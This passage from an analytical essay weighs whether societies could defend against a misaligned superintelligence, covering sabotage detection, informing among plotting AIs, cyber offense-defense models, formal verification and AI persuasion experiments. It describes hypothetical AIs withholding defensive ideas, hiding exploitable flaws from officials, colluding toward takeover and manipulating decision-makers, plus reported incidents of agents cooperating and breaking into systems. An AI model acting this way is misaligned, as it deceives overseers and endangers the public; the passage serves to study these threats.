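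The AI's risk of being caught depends on how many ideas it has to withhold. Suppose human experts have a 30 per cent chance of thinking of any particular one. If the AI withholds five, they will think of at least one 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but if it withholds only one, they will usually miss it. They also have to recognize the omission as suspicious, even though two honest panels of experts would also produce different lists.

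Kokotajlo thought this last difficulty was decisive and compared the AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten reforms that would stop the company's leaders from gaining too much power, and OpenAI might well be pursuing none of them. Few people would take that as proof of bad intentions. Finnveden replied that if all of OpenBrain's staff wanted better defences, their influence over the AI would be closer to the influence of the American government and most of civil society over OpenAI than to that of a few non-profits. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that distrusted its AI, but he was imagining one where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few employees were worried.

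Comparing lists would also miss a defence that exists but does not work. Viliam, another commenter, imagined an AI that supplied filters against every virus except the one it planned to release. Filters would appear on both lists, and they would pass any test with ordinary viruses. Independent laboratories can catch cruder sabotage, since they can measure how much clean air a machine delivers without help from the AI that designed it. But they can only test for threats that somebody has thought of.

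Researchers could test Davidson's method on existing systems. They could train one AI to withhold or spoil a certain type of defensive idea, leave another honest, and see whether experts could tell the two apart by the AIs' proposals and designs. If the experts failed, there would be little reason to expect the method to work against a superintelligence. Success would be encouraging, but the sabotaging AI in the race ending would be far more capable than the one in the experiment.

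### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

Using several AI designers would make sabotage harder if at least one of them were honest. If none were honest, people would have to rely on one plotter informing on the others. Davidson thought a plotter was more likely to do this than Finnveden did.

An AI plotting with others would do better to inform on them if it expected to get more from the reward than from the takeover. Suppose three AIs have a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success, after which each would get a third of the world's resources. To an AI that wants as much as possible, a place in the plot is worth 0.9 × 1/3, or 30 per cent of the total. A commenter called GideonF suggested that people might offer an informer 80 per cent. Informing would then be the better choice if the AI thought there was more than a 37.5 per cent chance that people would believe it, defeat the others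 and keep their promise. An offer of 10 per cent would be too small even if the AI were certain to receive it.

Davidson replied that a large offer might be unnecessary, since an AI could value each additional share of resources less than the one before. If 10 per cent would satisfy it completely, it would choose whichever side was more likely to deliver. He added that a few people could make such an offer without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden accepted the point about satisfaction but was concerned with AIs that always want more. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that humans would make those AIs a large enough credible offer, even if it would prevent the takeover.

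They also disagreed about whose promises an AI should trust. Davidson argued that people can use courts and contracts, whereas conspirators are already lying and breaking the law. He compared the conspirators to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning. Finnveden expected the AIs to ensure that each kept some power over the others afterwards, so they would not need to rely on promises. He thought a few individuals would find it hard to give an AI legal rights that later governments could not take away. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, went further and argued that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that any tool it gave them for the purpose might be rigged.

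Davidson's argument has the advantage that one informer is enough. If five plotters each had a 10 per cent chance of informing and decided independently, the chance that at least one would inform would be 41 per cent. But if they all reasoned the same way, either all would inform or none would, and the chance would be only 10 per cent. Similar training would therefore help the plotters here too.

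People would still have to believe an AI that informed on another. A dishonest AI could accuse an honest rival, and Finnveden expected that once AIs were capable enough, humans would be unable to tell which was right. Davidson thought some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its company's control. He conceded that a clever AI might stick to plots too complicated for another AI to explain, though this would limit what it could attempt.

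The July incident gives Finnveden some support. The agents cooperated without first agreeing on how to share the benefits, and some got information for the rest by giving up their own chance of passing the test. When they began to worry about impostors, some adopted digital signatures to prove who wrote each message. But the investigators describe no reward for informing on the others, and some of the few agents that considered informing saw no way to reach a human.

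A better test would put AIs from rival developers in the same situation, give them a working channel to a human, and vary the reward for using it. Governments could set up such a channel before the results are in, by giving every military AI a direct line to inspectors who do not work for its supplier. The inspectors could build a record of giving small rewards for reports that proved true.

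## Whether defences can withstand superintelligent hacking

A flaw in widely used software could make separate defences fail together, and an attacker can search for such flaws on purpose. Buterin's second condition is that Consensus-1 cannot use them to disable every defence at once. In *My response to AI 2027*, he admits that he is more optimistic than most experts in computer security. Many of them think the best anyone can do is repair flaws as they are found and deter attackers by stockpiling flaws to use against them.

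### Buterin's case for defence

He first argues that the rate of programming mistakes, measured in flaws per thousand lines of code, has been falling in software written with the best security techniques. Engineers have also become better at isolating critical code. They minimise the amount of code that everything else depends on, and run other programs in a "sandbox", an enclosure that stops a faulty program from interfering with the rest of the machine.

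Developers also see their code before anyone else. If AI that excels at finding flaws is widely available, they can run it on every new version and fix what it finds before release. Buterin therefore expects the "endgame" of computer security to strongly favour defence. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent flaw finder would find many flaws.

He expects two kinds of flaw to survive even in the long run. Some will remain because human intentions are complicated, and a program can follow its instructions exactly without doing what its owner wanted. Others will remain in software where security matters little, because companies will use cheaper programming to produce more code rather than safer code. He thinks neither kind applies to the question "can an attacker gain root access to the thing keeping us alive?", where root access means complete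 control of a computer.

The claim that the rate of mistakes is falling has the weakest support. Buterin's trend line comes from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from web searches. Counts of flaws per line also depend on how hard people have looked for flaws. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says he could only give a vague answer when people asked whether attackers or defenders were winning. He points to better data from Jason Healey and Tarang Jain, who track threats, vulnerabilities and consequences across the whole internet. Research published by Aspen Digital under the same three headings suggests that defenders may finally be gaining, especially in software security. This fits Buterin's claim, but past trends mostly describe contests between human attackers and defenders.

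Buterin argues that flawless code should be possible in the world described in *AI 2027*, where 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI each think thousands of times faster than a person. If they could not write it, he says, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good answer to the view that AI will be brilliant at attack and useless at defence. But in the scenario's race ending, those copies work for the attacker, so the defenders would have to rely on weaker AI.

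### How more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. They count "zero days", flaws that an attacker has discovered and the defenders have not. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defenders find, with neither A nor D larger than N. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to have

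usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows the result for a system with 1,000 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 250 | 188 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 750 | 188 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mainly give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, the attacker increasingly discovers ones the defenders have already repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern in a model of land invasion, where an attacker can exploit gaps in a thinly held front until the defenders have enough troops to cover all of it.

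In the model, there is also a limit to what a superintelligent attacker could gain. Suppose a developer finds 99 per cent of 1,000 serious flaws, and a stronger attacker finds half of the ten that remain. The attacker then has five usable flaws. An attacker of unlimited ability would have all ten, only twice as many. If the developer found 99.9 per cent, even an attacker of unlimited ability would have just one. Defenders therefore don't have to be as clever as the attacker, provided they can find nearly all the flaws in their own systems.

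Five flaws could still be more than enough. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows. This is why isolation matters so much to Buterin's argument. If the essential code makes up 1 per cent of the system and flaws are evenly spread, it contains about ten of the original 1,000. If defenders find 99 per cent of those, an average of 0.1 remains, and an attacker who finds half of what remains has roughly a 5 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw.

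These results depend on defenders getting near the bottom of the table. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted that defenders' searches did much good, because an attacker was unlikely to find the same flaws. Old figures from the researcher Katie Moussouris, reported in Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, put the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders found at 9 per cent in young software and only 0.8 per cent in mature software. If 0.8 per cent is the share of attackers' flaws that defenders also knew about, the model implies that defenders had found less than a hundredth of the total. That would put them at the very top of the table, where better tools for everyone help the attacker.

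The supply of flaws may also be hard to exhaust. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether flaws could be mathematically "dense", meaning that there is always another between any two. Defenders would then never come close to finding them all. Even if the number is finite, developers constantly change their programs and can add new flaws during the search, which the model assumes does not happen. A team that introduces 100 serious flaws a month and takes a month to find each one always has about 100 outstanding. AI is also speeding up the introduction of flaws, since people with little training now use it to write software they cannot check.

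On the other hand, the two sides' searches may not be independent. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender. Similarity between models makes them poor checks on one another, but here it would help the defender.

An AI that finds security flaws would not protect the defenders if it were itself the attacker. In the race ending, the American government would presumably ask Agent-5 to secure its computers. If there were 1,000 flaws, Agent-5 could find them all, report 995 and hide the five most useful for an attack. Officials would see security improve more than it ever had before. They need a way to rule out flaws that doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever searches for them.

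### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification is one possible defence against superintelligent hacking. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the code always does it. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only a selection.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished the main proof in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and covered about 8,700 lines of code. It took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent building tools that others could reuse, compared with about two person-years to design and write the kernel. Testing had found 16 defects,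 and the proof work uncovered another 144.

The 2009 proof guarantees that the kernel's code, written in the programming language C, behaves as specified. This rules out classes of mistakes such as writing data to the wrong part of memory. Later proofs showed that, on certain processors and in suitable configurations, one program cannot read or change another's data without permission, and that the machine code the computer runs matches the C code. If the proofs' assumptions hold, even a superintelligent attacker cannot find a flaw of the kinds they exclude, because none exists.

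DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested the approach on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. It gave professional hackers full control of one part of the onboard computer, which seL4 kept separate from the rest. They could crash their own part but could not escape it or disturb the flight. This is close to what Buterin wants for essential systems, where an attacker could break into some of the software without reaching the part that keeps people alive.

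The obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it takes. At the rate of the seL4 project, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, and a modern operating system has tens of millions of lines. AI could change this. Writing proofs is unusually suitable work for an untrusted AI because a proof checker can be a small, simple program that people examine themselves, and it accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. Agent-5 could leave a flaw unreported, but the checker would reject any proof that the flaw was absent, unless the checker was faulty or the specification allowed the flaw.

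Language models could already write some proofs of this kind in 2023. That year, a system called Baldur, combined with an earlier tool, proved about two-thirds of 6,336 theorems written for Isabelle, the proof software used for seL4. These were separate theorems, most of them much easier to prove than the correctness of a complete kernel, but AI models have improved a great deal since.

### What a proof leaves out

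The specification can be wrong. For example, an air-defence system might provably fire only at aircraft marked as hostile in the cities' shared record, while its specification allowed the wrong official to edit that record. Buterin treats such mistakes as irrelevant to the systems that keep people alive. He is probably right about a kernel, where a rule such as "no program may change another's memory without permission" is short enough for experts to examine. But nobody can write an equally precise rule for telling a drone from an airliner in a camera image. Engineers could prove that aircraft-recognition software has no other powers, but not that it always recognizes aircraft correctly.

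A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. A manufacturer that secretly altered a chip could defeat even flawless software. Buterin wants makers of critical chips to design their production lines so that others can verify each step. He mentions IRIS, a project that uses infrared light to inspect the inside of a finished chip, as a starting point. Because chip production is so concentrated, a small country would struggle to avoid suspect hardware by buying elsewhere.

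Computers can also leak information through "side channels", such as how long they take to do something or how much power they use. In 2018, researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets this way through a feature that made them faster. Even programs that met their specifications could be affected, because the leak depended on timing, which the specifications did not cover. The standard seL4 proofs do not cover timing either.

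People with legitimate access are another weakness. If an employee has permission to shut down a water plant, a computer that is working correctly will carry out the command. Owners also make mistakes when they set up otherwise sound systems, for example by giving a program more access than it needs. AI can help find these mistakes. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used such models to look for them in its own cloud platform. Proofs would catch some of these mistakes if somebody specified the intended settings, but they cannot show whether an authorized person has been bribed, threatened or misled.

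Old industrial equipment is probably the hardest to secure. Power stations and waterworks keep controllers running for decades, and the engineers who designed many of them assumed that no attacker could reach them. Their makers may no longer exist, and replacing them may require shutting down the plant. It is cheaper to keep the old controller and put a small, verified device in front of it that passes on only a short list of safe commands. The device could block any command to open a dam's gates beyond a fixed limit, even if the command came from the plant's own computers. It would not protect against someone with physical access to the controller.

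### What AI hackers and defenders could do in 2026

Hacking by AI is still far from superintelligent, but it has improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial equipment.

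AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model did better. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download and run its trained parameters). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes that assessment.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
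|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | not reported |

AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured in human working time, for models to complete it with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing slightly less than threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI's tests can hardly measure the newest models, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

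These networks were much easier targets than a well-run air-defence system. They had no defenders watching them, the model already had a foothold inside, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the models it tested were fairly easy to detect, but it put the cost of a full attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. At that price, an attacker could try each of 500 cities once for £32,500 and could accept failing in nearly all of them.

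Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its AI to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and it sometimes invented results that its operators had to check. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was more worrying because OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw on their way to the company's working systems. Woodward and Rogoyski fairly blame OpenAI for isolating the agents poorly, but better isolation would not have repaired the flaw.

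Defenders have gained from the same abilities. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and the developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May, according to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

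Despite those impressive numbers, it is unclear how many flaws remain. Mozilla had nearly finished if Firefox started with 300 flaws, but had barely begun if it started with 10,000. Developers could estimate the total by running two independent tools and comparing the results. Suppose each tool found 271 flaws, and 200 of these were the same. The total would be about 271 × 271/200, or 367, leaving about 25 undiscovered. If only 20 were the same, the estimated total would rise to nearly 3,700. Similar AI models would find too many of the same flaws, making the estimate too low, so at least one of the tools should work in a very different way.

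### The delay before a repair takes effect

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it. Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that attackers permanently lose a flaw once it is patched, but this is true only on machines that have the patch.

In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers that had not installed the fix and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the known flaws it examined in devices that connect them to the internet, and that the median fix took 32 days. If 500 cities fixed a flaw in their air-defence software at the same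 rate, about 230 would remain open to attack.

Better tools for finding flaws can lengthen the delay for a while. Suppose a developer finds and repairs 100 flaws a month, and AI then lets it find 500 but repair only 150. The backlog grows by 350 a month, and anyone who steals the list of unrepaired flaws learns many ways to break in. Woodward and Rogoyski think this may be the most immediate problem, since AI is already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. AI can write repairs too, as competitors showed in a two-year DARPA contest that ended in 2025, but the owner of a hospital or power station still has to check that a repair does not break something else.

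Operators have reason to be cautious about installing updates immediately. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. If every city installed updates within minutes, a mistake by one supplier, or an attacker inside it, could disable systems in all of them. An operator might instead install each update on a tenth of its machines and wait an hour before continuing. Even an hour could be too long if an attacker needs only minutes to exploit the flaw that a published update fixes, so the machines still waiting would have to go offline or run with fewer functions.

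City governments are likely to be among the slowest to adopt AI defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old systems and too little money or staff to adopt such defences while their attackers improve. Buterin's localized authorities would include many such organisations. Ordinary criminals can overwhelm even national governments. Costa Rica declared a state of emergency in 2022 after a campaign of ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays.

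The time defenders have depends on who gets the strongest models first. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. If responsible developers get each new model first, they have roughly that long to find flaws and get repairs installed before anyone can download a model that hacks equally well. A disciplined organisation could do this in time, but the slower half of Verizon's sample would not. In the race ending, the attacker is itself the newest model, and everyone else has older tools. Even if Buterin is right about the long run, it could then come too late to help defenders.

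### Keeping essential services running

A society can survive an attack without every computer being secure. Losing its banks, shops and office networks for a month would be a disaster, but people could live through it if they still had water, power, hospitals and air defence. Defenders could therefore concentrate their best tools and proofs on a fairly small amount of code. Their first priorities would also include the systems that deliver repairs to everything else and, in nuclear-armed countries, those that control the weapons.

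Buterin's condition is even easier to meet, because some cities' defences can fall as long as others hold. Suppose again that the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in a city's essential code. If each of 500 cities has different code of the same quality, the attacker can expect to get into about 25 but has practically no chance of getting into all of them.

Defenders who use many different programs will struggle to make each one as secure as a single shared program. If they can find 990 of the 1,000 flaws in one program, the same effort divided among ten different programs with 1,000 flaws each finds only 99 in each. If the essential part of each program has ten flaws, about nine of them remain, and an attacker who finds half of those has four or five ways into each program. Using many different programs is therefore a mistake while finding flaws takes a lot of effort,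 and becomes attractive once AI makes it easy. Until then, cities would do better to share a small, verified core that many experts have examined and to vary the software around it.

They should also prepare for the core to fail. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities restored it within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to operate the switches by hand. A company that had replaced those crews with robots on the same network could not have done this. A cautious city would therefore keep enough trained people to run its water and power without computers, and make them practise. It could not do the same for air defence, where a crew may have six seconds to react to a drone. Nets and manually aimed guns would still work, but radars and interceptor drones depend on software, so they are among the best candidates for the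 expensive work of proof.

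## Whether people would still choose to defend themselves

Filters, interceptor drones and trained crews cost money every year, and someone has to keep approving the spending. Buterin's third condition is that people still want to defend themselves. In *My response to AI 2027*, he warns that an AI could convince a critical mass of people that defense is unnecessary and that anyone who attempts it is a criminal. People may be easy to convince of the second claim, since shooting down a drone can already be a crime in the United States.

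An attacker could persuade the public, persuade a few officials, or perform so well that nobody suspects it. How many people it has to win over depends on the defence. It needs a majority of the council to cancel a city's order for interceptor drones. But it could defeat the city's protection against a disease as contagious as measles by convincing one family in twenty that air filters are noisy and useless, since the defences would have to cover at least 97 per cent of transmission. Viliam, the commenter who imagined the rigged filters, suggested that an attacker could also make preparing for disaster low-status and distract people with culture wars.

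### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four experiments that Oxford and AISI researchers ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

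The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points relative to the control group. The table shows how people did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
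| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

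The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. If volume is the main mechanism, human reading speed may limit how persuasive even a superintelligence can be, though it might find another way to persuade people.

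*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people and 19 models, also gives some reason to doubt that persuasion will improve as fast as hacking has. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than 1 point. Training for persuasion helped more, and raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. An attacker therefore would not need the strongest AI to persuade people, but extending these trends to superintelligence is guesswork.

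In the last of the four Oxford and AISI experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

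The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The approaches that changed opinions most were no better than others at getting people to sign. An attacker might therefore find it easier to mobilize citizens who already resent paying for air defence than to convert those who want it.

### From an opinion to a disarmed country

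Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When donors received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

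Shorter follow-ups fit the same pattern. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,104 American Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, some of them about how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later, those who had discussed Republicans felt only very slightly warmer towards them than the rest.

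If the effects of AI persuasion fade, that would be a serious obstacle to an attacker that had to keep a whole country uninterested in defence for years, unless people talked to its AI every day. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. Fading would hardly matter in a committee meeting, because the effect only has to last until the vote.

Giving away a pound is also very different from giving up an air force. The donor risks nothing, makes the decision alone and hears from one side. A parliament that proposes to scrap the country's air force will hear from generals, manufacturers, opposition parties and frightened voters, usually for months. The participants were also volunteers paid to read long messages from a stranger, and most voters would not read them. These differences make it unlikely that anyone could talk a country into dismantling defences it already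 has and values.

But much of what Buterin proposes does not exist yet, so an attacker may only need to delay it. Officials can commission another review or postpone filters for schools until next year's budget without changing their minds dramatically or openly deciding to weaken the country's defenses. The experiments measured whether AI could get people to do something small, and persuading them to do nothing may be easier.

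### Buterin's two remedies

Buterin wants a less uniform information environment and AI that defends its user. He thinks the internet is already slowly fragmenting as people leave the big shared platforms, and he welcomes this despite the chaos. An attacker that controls one network then reaches only some of the public. However, fragmentation also makes it harder to spread a true warning, such as an outbreak alert that most people in a city need to believe within days.

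Taiwan is a partial example of how a society can have a variety of fact-checking tools without government control. Audrey Tang, its first digital minister, says the government deliberately left oversight of disinformation to volunteer groups, most of them open-source. One group, Cofacts, lets anybody flag a suspicious message and publishes clarifications, some written by AI. Several companies offer competing checkers. But according to Tang, reports from all these tools end up on one dashboard, where professional fact-checkers examine them. An attacker who corrupted the dashboard could mislead users of every tool at once.

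Buterin wants the defensive AI to run on the user's own device and be explicitly loyal to that user. His example is Message Checker, an app from the Taiwanese company Gogolook that scans messages on the phone for dangerous links, fraudulent cryptocurrency addresses and known rumours. Tang explains that the app reads each message when the notification appears, so nobody has to break the encryption that protects messages in transit. Yang's *Gogolook launches a new messaging fraud prevention app* describes a trial feature that also summarizes the day's notifications. Such a feature is convenient, but whoever controlled it could keep information from the user.

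Checking a link against a list is much easier than judging whether an adviser is misleading a minister, but it is hard to get people to use even simple tools. In March 2023, about two-thirds of Taiwanese had no anti-fraud software on their devices, Tang told the Taipei Times (2023). A government app for reporting scams was downloaded 12,501 times during its trial, in a country of about 23 million, and only 1,547 people reported anything (Taipei Times, 2024). But those people submitted 22,793 reports, of which 6,015 turned out to be fraud, and the big platforms removed more than 5,700 posts.

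Two experiments have tested something closer to what Buterin wants. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people each make four decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or where to invest. In two of the four, the AI secretly pushed for a particular choice, usually a worse one, and succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time. For some participants, a second AI watched the conversation and sent them private warnings, which cut the success rate to 30.4 per cent, even though it was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. The second AI also made people more suspicious of honest AI, and the share who made the sensible choice with an honest assistant fell by 8.6 percentage points.

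These false alarms matter because most conversations are honest. If 1% are hostile, the guardian prevents about 0.35 bad decisions and spoils about 8.5 good ones in every 100 conversations. That is a poor trade-off for someone choosing a hotel, but a reasonable one for an official whose mistake could leave a country undefended.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested four ways of warning people in an experiment with 150 participants. Only brief warnings at the moment of manipulation clearly helped, cutting the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response made a clear difference. About 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so a warning can apparently protect people who would not have noticed the manipulation themselves.

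### Whether a trustworthy guardian would exist

Buterin imagines a contest between a superintelligent persuader and a person with a "slightly less" superintelligent analyser. Kokotajlo replies that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain has no rival with a trustworthy AI of nearly equal strength. Its Chinese competitor's AI might be strong enough, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust it. Academics or a small company might learn to build a loyal human-level AI in 2028, but by then Agent-5 could use regulation and distractions to hold them back. Kokotajlo challenges Buterin to write an alternative scenario and predicts that Buterin will get stuck on who builds the analysers and when.

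The guardian experiment is relevant to the part of this objection about strength. In simulations where AI models also played the people making decisions, manipulators succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a guardian, 13.5 per cent with a weak one and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the manipulator. Most of the benefit came from having any guardian at all. But Wachowiak and colleagues found that individual models were poor stand-ins for real people, and the gap between their models was tiny compared with the gap between an academic project and Agent-5. A guardian also has to read what the manipulator writes, so a much stronger manipulator could try to persuade the guardian too.

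Kokotajlo's point about loyalty is harder to answer. One option is to keep copies of models finished before the suspect AI existed, since it cannot have corrupted them. They would be years out of date and might have faults of their own, but they could still detect that an adviser kept recommending the removal of off-switches. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, thought being able to test an AI's loyalty by 2028 might matter more than being able to build a loyal one. Agent-5 would then have to prevent people from discovering a good test, which he thought could be a real constraint on an AI only somewhat smarter than people.

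Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, doubts that anyone would build the guardians in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, written before he had read Buterin's essay, he asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, delusions that some people develop during long conversations with chatbots. He argued that if defensive AI naturally stayed ahead, somebody would have built that AI before the problem appeared. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

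The obstacle does not seem to be purely technical. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of debaters cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, although delusions may be much harder to shift. But OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that validated users' delusions before withdrawing it, which fits Yudkowsky's account of how companies behave. Buterin expects demand for protection against scams to pay for better tools. Customers can see which products work against scams because scams happen every day, but they could not compare products after a successful takeover. A good scam filter might also be useless against an adviser that never asks for money.

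### Protecting only the decision-makers

Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult in the time *AI 2027* allows, but says it may be unnecessary. If everything important happens within one election cycle, voters will not get a say, so it is enough to protect politicians, civil servants and some company staff. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs.

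The argument is strong for committee decisions. Suppose an attacker needs six of ten votes, the number that kept Agent-4 running, and the members decide independently. If the attacker has a 65.4 per cent chance of persuading each member, it wins the vote 76 per cent of the time. If guardians cut that chance to 30.4 per cent, it wins only 5 per cent of the time. The benefit disappears if all ten members use the same guardian and the attacker learns to fool it. Guardians from different companies may also share the attacker's faults.

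Defence against disease depends partly on households, because officials can order air filters for schools and offices but cannot make every family run one at home or stay in after a positive test. Buterin's preference for local control also increases the number of people who need protection from persuasion. If 500 cities each have 20 officials with a say over defence, 10,000 people would need protection instead of a few dozen, although an attacker would also have to persuade more people.

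None of this helps much if leaders trust an AI because it has served them well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more followed its manipulative recommendations more often. They also cite a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79 per cent followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. A misaligned AI could give excellent advice for years, during which a guardian looking for manipulation would find none.

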